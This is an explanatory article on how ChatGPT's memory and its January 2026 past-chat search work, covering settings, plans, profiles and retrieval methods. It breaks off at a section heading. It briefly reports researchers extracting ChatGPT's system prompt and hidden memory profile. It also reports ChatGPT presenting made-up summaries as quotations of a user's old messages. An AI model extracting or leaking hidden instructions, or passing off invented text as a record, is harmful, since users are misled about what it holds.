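# How ChatGPT searches past conversations: the January 2026 memory update

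## What OpenAI released in January 2026

People with long ChatGPT histories often want to find something in them, such as a recipe or the details of a plan. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now finds specific details from past conversations "more reliably" when a user asks about them. The three-sentence announcement appeared in the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI's running log of changes to the product. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT lists each past chat it uses in an answer as a source, which the user can open and read, and that the improvement is available worldwide to subscribers to two paid plans, Plus and Pro.

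OpenAI wrote "more reliably" in the note but gave no success rate for before or after the update, and did not explain what it had changed inside the product. It said the search works only when the Reference chat history setting is on.

### Why ChatGPT has to look things up

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and chatting does not change them, so the model itself keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends.

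The model has a context window, which is all the text it can read at once while it writes a reply. ChatGPT can follow a single chat because the software puts the earlier messages back into the window along with each new one. A new chat starts without them. If a recipe from last spring is to affect today's answer, the software must first copy some text about that recipe into today's window. ChatGPT's "memory" is text that OpenAI stores on its servers, some of which the software copies into the window.

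The window is small compared with a long chat history. According to OpenAI's *Pricing* page, free users in June 2026 had a window of 27,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, for the standard model. Only about 12 pages of text were available for the user's own input because, as a footnote explains, OpenAI's instructions, the model's own working and any memories share the window. Someone who exchanges 1,000 words a day with ChatGPT would fill that window in three weeks and have about eighteen windows' worth of text after a year. The higher plans have larger windows, but a few years of heavy use will outgrow those too.

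So the software has to select what to give the model. One method, which OpenAI has used in some form since April 2025, is to load a prepared description of the user into new chats. The other, which the January announcement covers, is to search for a particular conversation when a question calls for one.

### The setting that controls it

Reference chat history is a setting under Personalization in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, when the setting is on, "relevant information from your past conversations may be added to new ...". This is a fair plain-language description of copying text into a context window.

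ChatGPT also keeps saved memories, a list of separate facts about the user, which has its own switch. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, turning off saved memories also turns off Reference chat history, so a subscriber who disables the list would lose the search of old chats too. With saved memories on, the user can turn Reference chat history on or off separately. Some accounts now show different memory controls because OpenAI redesigned the feature in June 2026.

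OpenAI says that even with all the relevant settings on, ChatGPT searches past conversations only when the context is likely to improve the response. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which are quick responses to common factual questions that use neither past chats nor memory.

### A test on launch day

TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) gives the most concrete early account of the change. It reports that before the update, when users asked what they had been discussing a year earlier, ChatGPT usually replied that it couldn't access the full chat history that far back. It then made some not very helpful suggestions, such as searching the browser history.

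On 15 January, TechRadar's senior editor for AI, a Plus subscriber, asked ChatGPT, "What was I asking you a year ago?" ChatGPT briefly displayed a "remembering" message, then gave a detailed breakdown of the editor's questions from that time, including requests to analyse the films of the Danish director Nicolas Winding Refn. A Sources button at the bottom of the reply opened a panel with direct links to the original conversations, which the editor revisited. The editor did not need to update the app to use the feature.

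This is useful as evidence because of the links. ChatGPT could have invented a plausible history, and an editor with only the summary might not have noticed. With the links, the editor could open the old chats in one click and easily catch an invention.

TechRadar's test was one question on one account. For the "before" half, TechRadar described what ChatGPT usually did rather than publishing the same account's answer to the same question from a day earlier. The question was also easy, since almost any real topic from early 2025 would have counted as a correct answer. OpenAI's claim is about finding specific details, which is harder. TechRadar gave ChatGPT "a good chance" of finding a chili sauce recipe from a year ago, but did not report trying to find one. GPT-5.2, the main model in ChatGPT in January 2026, left the service on 12 June 2026, so the test is better evidence that the feature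 worked at launch than of how well it works now.

### How far back the search reaches

OpenAI's release note contains no time limit, but the update was soon associated with recalling chats from a year ago. That figure came from TechRadar's headline and test question, in which a journalist asked about chats of that age. Four days later, Business Today's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT with smarter history search and memory* (2026) attributed the figure to OpenAI, reporting that the release note promised recall of anything from a year-old recipe to a project plan from months before. Neither example is in the note. OpenAI's launch-day post on X, which TechRadar reproduced, mentioned recipes and workouts but gave no dates.

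Tibor Blaho, who posts on X about changes to ChatGPT's web app, gave a much longer range. On 16 January, Blaho wrote that Plus and Pro users could now search their "full chat history back to account creation" through a new internal tool. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users* (2026) reproduces the post and is based on it. OpenAI has not confirmed the range in its release notes.

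It does agree with what OpenAI has stated elsewhere. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT draw on old chats in April 2025, it wrote in an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that the feature "references all your past conversations". OpenAI's October 2026 help page adds that there is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history. User reports are also consistent with this, though they are limited evidence. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) included posts from two users. One credited the update with recalling intricate details from "years ago", and the other found that it could answer by date as well as by topic.

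The search most likely covers every conversation still in the account's history, however old. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so the earliest users would have had a little over three years of conversations to search at launch. Nothing in the record supports a one-year cut-off. Temporary Chats are out of range unless the user saves them, because ChatGPT otherwise leaves them out of the history. The search may also miss things in conversations it covers. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail from past chats, and advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want it to take into account.

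### A worldwide launch, with a European catch

OpenAI's previous big step in this area, the April 2025 feature, reached Europe late. It went to Plus and Pro subscribers first, but McKay's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember Your Past Conversations* reported that OpenAI had left out the UK, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland because those markets required additional regulatory review.

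The gap lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI extended the feature to Plus and Pro subscribers in those countries on 8 May 2025. Reference chat history was off by default in Europe, so subscribers had to turn it on themselves, whereas accounts elsewhere that already had memory enabled received the upgrade automatically.

OpenAI released the January 2026 search in every country, but the search depends on a setting that was off by default in Europe in May 2025. If OpenAI kept that default, European subscribers who had not changed the setting since then could not use the search until they turned it on. The number of people who could use it without doing anything was probably a good deal lower in Europe than in the United States.

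### Which plans have it

The two ChatGPT plans in the January note are Plus, which costs $20 a month, and Pro, which cost $200 a month in January. OpenAI has since added versions of Pro at $100 (April 2026) and $500 (September 2026). The two tiers below Plus, Free and the low-cost subscription Go, began to carry advertising in February 2026, at first in the United States. Organisations buy Business, which OpenAI called Team until August 2025, or the larger Enterprise and Edu plans.

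OpenAI has announced the improved search only for the Plus and Pro plans. On 5 May 2026, it reported that ChatGPT had become faster at searching past conversations, again naming Plus and Pro.

ChatGPT's memory is more limited for free users. In April 2025, Search Engine Journal noted that ChatGPT could use their saved memories but not their chat history. On 3 June 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on their recent conversations too. OpenAI called this a "lightweight version" that provided short-term continuity, and contrasted it with the longer-term understanding that Plus and Pro users got. A year later OpenAI still listed "Memory with past chats" on the free plan as "Limited", without defining the limit. Replies to free users can therefore draw on old chats, but OpenAI has never promised them that ChatGPT will find a particular detail from long ago.

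Two later changes are easy to mistake for extensions of the January search. In June 2026 OpenAI redesigned how ChatGPT keeps its general picture of the user up to date, but did not mention finding old details on request. The redesign went first to Plus and Pro users in the United States, with Free and Go users to follow over the next few weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI gave every plan a better sidebar search box for chats, projects, images and documents. The user types a query and opens a result, and the model does not use the result to write an answer.

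The Go plan has the most misleading description, because OpenAI advertises it with "longer memory", which sounds like access to older chats. On a help page about a Go promotion in India, OpenAI explains the phrase as a larger context window that keeps conversations flowing. A larger window lets the model read more text at once, but doesn't directly affect whether ChatGPT can find a chat from last year.

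The evidence that Business did not get the update is indirect. The day after the launch, the blogger Hoeijmakers (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Memory Has Quietly Changed (Plus & Pro)* that the update did not apply to Business, where memory remained deliberately limited. OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT Business* release notes do not mention the search up to 18 June 2026. Companies do not log every change, so this omission is weak evidence alone, but it matches what Hoeijmakers, an outside user, observed. Business is not entirely cut off from old chats, since in April 2025 OpenAI promised the more basic chat-history feature to Team, Enterprise and Edu within a few weeks. Enterprise seems to have missed the January launch as well, because one user quoted by Tom's Guide was enthusiastic about the new recall and looked forward to getting it on that plan.

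OpenAI's current help page says only that memory features vary by plan, region and workspace settings, which does not resolve any of this. Hoeijmakers suggested checking by opening a new chat, referring to something from weeks ago, and seeing whether ChatGPT picks it up. On Free and Go, a link to an old chat under the reply is no longer conclusive, because OpenAI has shown past chats as sources on all consumer plans since May 2026. A better test on those plans is to ask about a small, specific detail from a conversation many months old.

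## What ChatGPT remembers without searching

Preloaded memory is text about a user that OpenAI's software adds to a new chat before the user asks a question, whether or not the question needs it. It began in 2024 as a list of separate facts. In April 2025 OpenAI added a profile that ChatGPT compiles from old chats, and in June 2026 a more capable version began to replace the list.

Preloaded memory suits things that matter in many chats, such as a user's diet or job. It works poorly for finding one detail from one old chat, because ChatGPT chooses what to keep before the user asks the question.

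### Saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024. The feature reached Plus subscribers in most countries that April and free users in September. This first version is the list that OpenAI now calls saved memories.

ChatGPT begins every chat with a system prompt, a block of instructions from OpenAI that users do not normally see. The day after the February announcement, the software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, which described a new tool called "bio". Bio is software that the model operates by writing messages in a set format. To save a fact, the model writes it in a message to bio, which stores the text and copies it into the system prompt of later chats under the heading "Model Set Context".

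In *How ChatGPT Memory Works*, Eric Hayes, an engineer at a startup, describes typing "Remember that I am a vegetarian when you recommend a recipe". ChatGPT added "Is a vegetarian" to the list, without the condition about recipes. From then on, that line would also be in the context window for chats about tax or football.

ChatGPT saves most entries without a request like that one. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined ChatGPT records that 80 people had obtained from OpenAI and donated to research. They searched for the confirmation message that the bio tool returns and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants. They then checked the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one, so ChatGPT had apparently made the other 96% of entries without being asked. A keyword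 check will miss some requests, especially in other languages, and most of the participants were European, but it would have to miss a great many for requests to account for most entries. The researchers also judged that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said.

In Hayes's tests, "I'm a software engineer" produced a saved memory, but "I'm a climber" and a question about bouldering near Bend, Oregon, on a coming trip did not. Hayes concluded that users have to be direct. These results can be consistent with the finding that users rarely ask for the memories ChatGPT saves, because ChatGPT doesn't save most personal remarks. Even in chats with at least one new memory, Dash and colleagues found an update after only about one message in eleven.

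### Why the list goes stale

The bio tool's instructions, in the copy that Hayes obtained, tell the model not to save short-term information, such as current projects or wishes, but some gets saved anyway. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk based on a year of studying how several assistants' memory works, Khemani (2026) shows a saved entry about an upcoming trip to Bengaluru. By the time of the talk, Khemani was in San Francisco and had no such trip planned, but the entry was still being included in every chat.

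This happens because ChatGPT adds a fact to the list during a conversation and has no routine for revisiting it. The entry stays unchanged until the user deletes it or says something in a later chat that prompts a change. Each entry carries a date, at least in the system prompts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted for Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025). A model could infer from an old date that a trip must be over, but it would have to do so again in every chat.

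Entries can also conflict. ChatGPT refused to remember that Hayes both was and wasn't a software engineer, and asked which was true. But it accepted 17 separate job descriptions for the same person, from "coder" to "database engineer". Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of the problem, a list containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each was true when the user said it, and neither denies the other, so a check for flat contradictions would pass them both.

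The list also had a size limit, and users could fill it. On 15 October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would rank saved memories automatically, starting with Plus and Pro users on the web. ChatGPT keeps the most relevant entries "top of mind" and moves others to the background. The ranking depends partly on how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the subject. Users can see the ranking, move an entry up or down, restore an earlier version of a memory, or turn the ranking off.

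OpenAI did not explain what happens to an entry once it moves to the background. Presumably it stays in storage but is no longer included in every chat, because otherwise the ranking would free no space. Hayes had already suspected that the limit had more to do with the context window than with storage.

Ranking memories by how recently and how often they come up should lower the entry for a trip that the user has stopped mentioning, but it does not correct the entry. After a few months, a detail from a single chat is also neither recent nor frequent, so ChatGPT is unlikely to recall it without searching when the user asks about it.

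### The profile of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to use past chats as well as the list. OpenAI described the addition as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones" and published little about how it worked. Users had no page where they could read these insights, but several people got ChatGPT to print them.

The most readable example is in Willison (2025), *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. Willison became suspicious when ChatGPT added a sign to an image without being asked. Willison then used a prompt circulating among other users to ask ChatGPT for the complete text under four headings, and the reply amounted to a profile of Willison.

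| Heading | What it holds | Examples from Willison's account |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Response Preferences | How the user seems to like answers | Wants practical content even when the tone is playful; often asks for recalculations or other sources |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Subjects that recur over months | Software work in Python, JavaScript, Rust and SQL, June 2024 to April 2025 |
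| Helpful User Insights | Facts about the person | Lives in Half Moon Bay, California; likes birdwatching, pelicans above all |
| User Interaction Metadata | Statistics about the account and device | Uses the iPhone app on a Plus plan; 63% of past conversations used one particular model |

The profile is detailed about things Willison did often. The software entry mentions SQLite (a database program), subscription billing through Stripe and the costs of three named cloud providers. Another entry records an interest in the carbon footprint of AI, aviation and orchestras, but omits that Willison had been comparing the emissions from training a language model with those from sending a symphony orchestra on tour.

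Rehberger found the same headings on two other accounts. The main one had 15 response preferences, 8 topic highlights and 14 insights, and some highlights went back to late 2023. The second, with only a few weeks of real use, had "Nothing yet" under insights. So ChatGPT was building the profile from a long stretch of history, not just the latest chats.

By the time of the talk, Khemani's profile had 16 sections and took up almost 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Khemani observed that ChatGPT updated it every few days. The entries were dense strings of keywords, which work because a modern model can connect a few clues to the current conversation.

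All of this comes from text that ChatGPT printed about itself, and models can generate false details. Rehberger found that an overview of the system prompt listed "3 memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Willison's statistics list him as active on two days out of the last one, which could be the model's error or a fault in OpenAI's records. The general layout is much better supported than the individual entries, because the same headings appeared in output from different accounts. It also fits OpenAI's later description of a background process that reads chat history.

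### How long exact words last

Rehberger's printouts had another section, Recent Conversation Content, which is the part of preloaded memory closest to a transcript. It listed about 40 of the latest chats, each with a time, a title of a few words and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies. Khemani's earlier notes on ChatGPT, which Willison quotes, describe the same arrangement but mention "selected messages" rather than all of them.

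In December 2025, a month before OpenAI improved the search, Manthan Gupta published a similar investigation. Gupta's account had 33 stored facts and digests of about 15 recent chats, which again included only the user's messages. Gupta found no sign that ChatGPT searched the full history. The 33 facts are close to the average in the Dash study, where people with memories had about 32 entries each.

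Gupta's account was on the Go plan, however, so it cannot show what Plus and Pro users had just before the January update. The list of recent chats may have been shorter because Go is a cheaper plan, or because OpenAI had shortened it for everybody since Rehberger's tests in May.

This method also can't rule out a search, because a model can print what is in its context window but can't inspect the software outside it. If ChatGPT searched old chats only when a question required it, a printout made at any other moment could look exactly like Gupta's. Rehberger's test is more convincing because it examined ChatGPT's behaviour. Rehberger asked three times about specific, one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no information about any of them. Three attempts are few, but Rehberger had expected to find a search.

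Hayes reached a different conclusion in an analysis that seems to date from the first half of 2025. ChatGPT could quote Hayes's messages exactly from chats up to two weeks old, and it could find the right messages from a description of their subject. Hayes inferred that ChatGPT was looking up relevant messages in an index and leaving out anything older than two weeks.

That is possible, but the list Rehberger found would produce much the same results without any lookup. Forty chats is two weeks' worth for someone who starts about three a day. If the user's exact messages from those chats are already in the window, the model only has to copy them. Hayes considered this explanation and rejected it because no such text had appeared when ChatGPT printed its context in other tests, but it did appear in Rehberger's. The list also leaves out ChatGPT's replies, which fits with Hayes being unable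 to get ChatGPT to quote its old answers accurately. It fits less well that ChatGPT sometimes gave Hayes's messages in the wrong order, since the list is dated, though models do make that mistake.

Whichever explanation is right, Hayes found that recall dropped sharply after two weeks. ChatGPT failed to find a March chat about the cryptocurrency Solana or a February request to summarise section 3.9 of a document. It did retrieve the fact that Hayes had asked for an Ethereum trading script in February and then for a more profitable one, but as a stored insight with a confidence rating rather than the original messages. For other old chats, ChatGPT produced summaries and presented them to Hayes as quotations.

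### What happens to a recipe

Willison's profile has an entry about cooking. It records that Willison has discussed making schug, a hot green sauce from Yemen, and has tested prickly pear syrup. The entry contains no quantities.

Suppose another user asks ChatGPT for a schug recipe in March. ChatGPT's recipe uses eight green chillies, two bunches of coriander and four cloves of garlic. The user makes it, finds it too hot, and tells ChatGPT that five would have been plenty. In November, the user asks how many chillies they settled on.

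For the first week or two, the list of recent chats could supply the number five, because the user typed it, but not the amount of garlic, which appeared only in ChatGPT's reply. Newer chats then push this one off the list, leaving only the profile. If its entry is like Willison's, it shows in November only that this user has made schug. ChatGPT can reply that it doesn't have the number. It can also make the same kind of error as Hayes's false quotations, giving a typical number of chillies for schug from its training, which the user may well mistake for a memory.

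A better summariser would not solve this, because the profile has little room. If a user's chats run to 1,000 words a day, a 3,000-word profile can keep about one word in 120 from a year of them. The profile also goes into every new chat, so each added line adds some computing to all of them. "Enjoys cooking and makes spicy sauces" could improve dozens of later answers, while "five chillies" will improve one. In March, nothing distinguishes that detail from the thousands of other small facts that the user will never ask about.

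Summarising can also turn a true record into a false one. Khemani's profile listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey in 2025, with overlapping dates. Khemani had asked ChatGPT about the two countries as alternatives, went to Thailand, and has never been to Turkey. The original chats would have shown that these were only plans. The profile presented both as past travel, so a reader could not tell which trip had happened. The overlapping dates suggested an error, but ChatGPT never checked them with Khemani.

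### Dreaming

OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* gives the company's first substantial account of how ChatGPT writes the profile. "Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that reads a user's chats. OpenAI now describes the April 2025 feature as the first version and labels it "Dreaming V0" in its comparisons, where the June release is V3.

Dreaming starts by reading many past conversations, whereas saved memories come from details recorded during a single conversation. Dreaming can therefore identify a preference that the user never stated as a fact to remember. OpenAI has not published how often dreaming runs.

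Dreaming then writes what OpenAI calls the memory state, an updated account of the user's preferences, projects and constraints. The big change from the list is that Dreaming can merge, reword or drop what it wrote before, so an old entry no longer stays just because nobody deleted it.

Dreaming also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The user in the example, now back home in California, asks for takeaway food that is still open. ChatGPT recommends places near the user's home if it has the updated memory, but restaurants in Singapore if it has the stale one.

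OpenAI published this example a month before the July it describes, so it illustrates the design rather than recording a real user's trip. The example also assumes that the user went. ChatGPT can tell from the date that July is over, but not that the trip took place. If the user had cancelled and never mentioned it, the same rewriting would produce a false memory, much like Khemani's holiday in Turkey. Khemani made the decision in a conversation at home, which ChatGPT couldn't read. Flight and hotel bookings in Khemani's email would have settled the matter, but connecting the email account did not lead ChatGPT to correct the profile.

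Finally, the software supplies the result to new chats. OpenAI says it provides "the freshest, most relevant context", which could mean that each chat gets the whole memory state or only a selection. Khemani says each chat gets the whole profile.

OpenAI reports that the new system did better than its predecessors on the company's own tests of recalling facts, following preferences and staying current.

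### The memory summary

The June release also added a memory summary, a page that describes in ordinary prose what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* lists categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education. Users can make corrections by typing into a box or highlighting a passage, or they can choose "Don't mention this again". In 2025, users needed a trick prompt to see anything similar.

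The summary page does not show the text that the model reads. According to Khemani, ChatGPT condenses the chats into a profile, then condenses that profile into something pleasant to look at. This is consistent with OpenAI's help page, which describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary page, or from sources that page does not display individually.

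So a user who finds no mention of schug on the page has learned very little, because the profile may have an entry that the page omits, and the chat with the recipe may still be in the history. The page is more useful for catching mistakes. If it had existed in 2025, Khemani might have noticed the mention of Turkey there.

### Cheaper to run, with more room

Repeatedly reading everyone's chats takes a lot of computing. Khemani separates this computing into two parts, updating the profile and feeding it to the model in every conversation. A company with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a longer profile and more frequent updates.

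OpenAI reports that it cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. This let it offer them the system for the first time, because no earlier version had been both good enough and affordable. It also doubled memory capacity for Plus and Pro users. OpenAI did not give a starting figure for either change or explain which of Khemani's two costs had fallen.

Doubling the profile's capacity doesn't make it much more likely to include the recipe. If the old limit was Khemani's 4,000 tokens, the new profile could hold about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words. That is only one word for every 60 in a year of the chats described above, and the capacity stays fixed as the history grows.

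### What dreaming replaced

For accounts with the new system, dreaming replaces the saved-memory list. The two worked together from April 2025 until June 2026 because, as OpenAI now acknowledges, dreaming was not good enough to work on its own. OpenAI calls the list "legacy saved memories" and lets users switch back to it in the memory settings if that option is available.

Some people want the saved memories list back. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user says they used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. The complaint is reasonable. The list was crude, but an entry kept its wording until somebody changed it, which is what a person wants from a standing rule. Dreaming can rephrase the rule or drop it as no longer relevant. Custom instructions, a separate box for telling ChatGPT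 how to respond, are now the safer place for such rules. In July 2026 OpenAI raised their limit for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters.

ChatGPT still needs to search past chats because Dreaming's design doesn't allow it to replace that search. Dreaming can preserve specific details. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT names the user's exact camera, housing and flashes. A profile should keep details like these because a keen photographer will mention them repeatedly. But the number of chillies in a sauce came up only once, so when the user asks for it in November, the only reliable record is the March conversation, which ChatGPT has to find.

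## How ChatGPT searches old conversations

OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT finds an old conversation, such as the March chat about schug, or how it picks out the right line. Outside observers have described some of the search's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI's developer guides explain a similar product in some detail. These sources give a good idea of the steps, but not of the exact method ChatGPT uses at each one.

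### The personal context tool

The day after the launch, Tibor Blaho reported a tool called "personal context", with the internal name PersonalContextAgentTool and the codename q7dr546. In a post that Tech Edition reproduced, he wrote that it "gets called for history-dependent questions". That matches OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response.

To search, the model writes a request to the tool, much as it writes to bio to save a memory. It then pauses while the software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and continues its reply afterward. The "remembering" message that TechRadar saw before ChatGPT's answer probably appears during that pause.

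In the best later account of the tool, a 2026 talk, Khemani says that the model writes the search queries itself and the tool returns summarised context. If so, the model that answers the user may never receive the exact text of the old chat. The word "Agent" in the tool's name is weak evidence that a second model reads the old chats and passes a summary to the first, because in the AI industry an agent is usually a model that works through several steps on its own.

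In 2025, Willison first guessed that ChatGPT used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software picks a few relevant passages from a large store and gives them to the model to read. Willison dropped the idea after reading Rehberger's investigation, which pointed to a summary loaded in advance. The January search tool does look like a form of RAG, and ChatGPT now has both the tool and the preloaded summary.

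In standard RAG, the software cuts text into pieces, converts each piece into numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. Khemani once assumed that every assistant's memory worked this way, but found that the products combined profiles and search tools in different ways. Khemani's tests could not rule out that ChatGPT's tool uses standard RAG internally, because an outsider sees only the queries and the results.

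The closest thing to a published design is OpenAI's *File search*, a guide to a product that lets other companies' applications search documents. OpenAI has not said that ChatGPT's memory uses the same software, but the guide is useful because it shows how OpenAI handles the same tasks in a product it has documented.

### Deciding whether to search

In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model, OpenAI says the model "intelligently decides" when more personalisation would help. In file search, the model similarly chooses when to call the tool. OpenAI has not published the instructions or training behind ChatGPT's choice.

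Some questions, such as "What was I asking you a year ago?", clearly require a search of past chats because the answer is only in the user's history. "How many chillies go in schug?" is harder to judge because ChatGPT can give a good general answer without searching. The user may have wanted the number from an earlier chat, but only a phrase such as "did we settle on" would show that. OpenAI's January promise covers finding details "when you ask", so explicitly mentioning the earlier chat is the safest wording.

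OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT use history without such a hint. In one of its May demonstrations, a user asks, "What new tea place should I try?" The older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, lists tea shops in San Francisco, where the user lives. GPT-5.5 Instant recommends new places based on the user's regular visits to a particular tea house and apparent preference for Taiwanese high-mountain teas over sugary drinks. OpenAI attributes the difference to past chats and connected data. It doesn't say whether the model searched for the tea house or already had it in the preloaded profile, so the example is better evidence of OpenAI's aim than of how the search works.

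ChatGPT doesn't use past chats or memory for fast answers, which it gives when it has a high-confidence answer ready and the question doesn't need a personal response. One of OpenAI's examples is which football team has won the most Super Bowls. Fast answers are available on every plan, and OpenAI intends to extend them to more kinds of question. Users who always want personalised answers can turn them off under Personalization.

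When this step fails, it is usually because ChatGPT doesn't search, which is hard to notice. The user asks about chillies, gets a sensible number for an average schug, and has no reason to suspect that their past conversations contained a better answer. Searching every time would avoid this, but it would slow down replies and fill the context window with old material that most questions don't need.

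### Writing the query

People's questions rarely work well as search queries. Halfway through a chat about dinner, the user might type "how many did we use in the end?" A search for that exact text would find very little, because it doesn't mention schug or chillies. The model has to work out what "many" refers to and write a query like "schug recipe number of chillies".

Khemani's observation that the model generates the queries fits this, but OpenAI has not published any of ChatGPT's queries or the rules for writing them. OpenAI's *File search* guide, which covers its developer product, lists rewriting the user's query as the tool's first task. The tool also breaks a complex question into several searches and can run them at the same time. If a user asked whether the March schug or the harissa from the summer was hotter, a short search for each sauce would probably work better than one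 long search for both.

Preloaded memory may help the model search old chats even when it doesn't contain the answer. If the profile records an interest in schug, the model could search for "schug", the word in the old chat, when the user asks about "that green sauce I make". OpenAI describes something similar for web search, where ChatGPT can add a remembered location or diet to a restaurant query.

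The search tool must have some way to select chats by date, perhaps a date range that the model fills in alongside the query. TechRadar's question about "a year ago" named no subject, so comparing its words with those of old chats would not have helped, yet ChatGPT returned topics from the right period. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has separate searches for topics and for periods of time, according to Khemani. OpenAI has not said how ChatGPT selects chats by date.

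A search can go wrong because the user misremembers the chat. They might ask about "the harissa from spring" when they mean the schug, or place a March conversation in January. If the model uses the wrong month as a strict date filter, the search will exclude the right chat.

### Dividing chats into passages

A long chat may cover dinner, a work email and a broken boiler. Scoring the whole chat at once would make the one line about chillies hard to find, so search software normally divides text into passages first. In File search, passages are 800 tokens (about 600 words) by default, and each shares 400 tokens with the next, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage should appear whole in another.

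At those settings a new passage starts every 400 tokens. Someone who exchanges 1,000 words a day with ChatGPT would produce roughly 1,200 passages a year, with most of the text stored twice. Modern search software can go through a collection that small quickly, so the difficulty is in picking the right passage.

Chats are harder to divide into passages than documents because people leave so much unsaid. The schug maker's remark that five would have been plenty could, on its own, be about chillies, eggs or guests. If it came straight after the recipe, the two are probably in the same passage. If the user added it a week later, after twenty messages about something else, it might be in a separate passage that never mentions schug. A search would then find the earlier passage, with "schug" and the number eight, but miss the remark about five.

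OpenAI has not disclosed whether or how ChatGPT divides conversations. ChatGPT could instead index a short summary of each chat and open the full text of the few that seem relevant. That would keep the recipe and the correction together, but details missing from the summary would be harder to find.

The company has been clearer about which conversations the search can reach. Projects, which group related chats, can have project-only memory. Chats outside such a project cannot refer to conversations inside it, so a recipe kept there would not turn up in an ordinary chat. Since August 2026, users have been able to change this setting on existing projects that they don't share with other people. The change can take a few hours to take effect.

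### Matching words

Two common ways to find candidate passages are comparing words and comparing meanings. File search uses both, but whether ChatGPT's memory uses either is unknown.

The usual formula for comparing words is BM25, short for "best matching". It gives a passage a score for each word in the query and adds the scores together. For one word, the score is:

rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

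Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and L is the length of the passage divided by the average length. The constants k and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity depends on how many passages contain the word:

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the total number of passages, n is the number that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If a user has 1,200 passages and "schug" appears in 3 of them, its rarity is about 5.8. If "recipe" appears in 150, its rarity is 2.1, and if "the" appears in 1,190, its rarity is 0.01. Containing "schug" therefore raises a passage's score far more than containing "recipe", and the common words in the question add almost nothing.

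The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and passage length. In a passage of average length, a word that appears once scores its rarity multiplied by 1. The multiplier rises to 1.57 for three appearances and 1.96 for ten, but always stays below 2.2, so each repetition adds less than the one before. In a passage twice the average length, the multiplier for a single appearance is 0.71, because a long passage is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

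BM25 is very good at finding unusual words, such as a surname or the title of a film. It fails when the question and the old chat use different words for the same thing. For example, "zhug" is another common spelling of "schug", but BM25 treats them as different words. A user who asks about "that spicy Yemeni sauce" won't find a chat that contains none of those words.

### Matching meanings

To compare meanings, the software needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of passages. They come from a separate model, trained on a great deal of text to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. In File search, the default embedding has 256 numbers.

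The software makes an embedding of the query too, and compares it with the embedding of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top part, a · b, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a closer match in meaning.

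Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the question about chillies is (3, 4) while the schug passage is (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both embeddings have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. For a passage about tax with the embedding (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity to the question is 0.

In a guide for developers, OpenAI says this kind of search finds similar results "even when they match few or no keywords". A search for the spicy Yemeni sauce should therefore find the chat about schug, however the user spelled the word.

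Embeddings are weak on exact details. *Tuning Reciprocal Rank Fusion in Agent Retrieval*, a guide on Google's developer forum, warns that they "wash away" distinctions between product codes, error codes and in-house acronyms, all of which are common in old chats. Embeddings would also handle Hayes's failed request for a summary of "section 3.9" badly, since a passage about section 3.8 of the same document would look almost identical.

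Embeddings also make it easier to confuse similar chats. Schug and harissa are both hot sauces made from chillies and garlic, and a user who makes both has probably complained to ChatGPT that each was too hot. The two conversations would have similar embeddings, and the question about how many chillies to use fits either.

### Combining the two rankings

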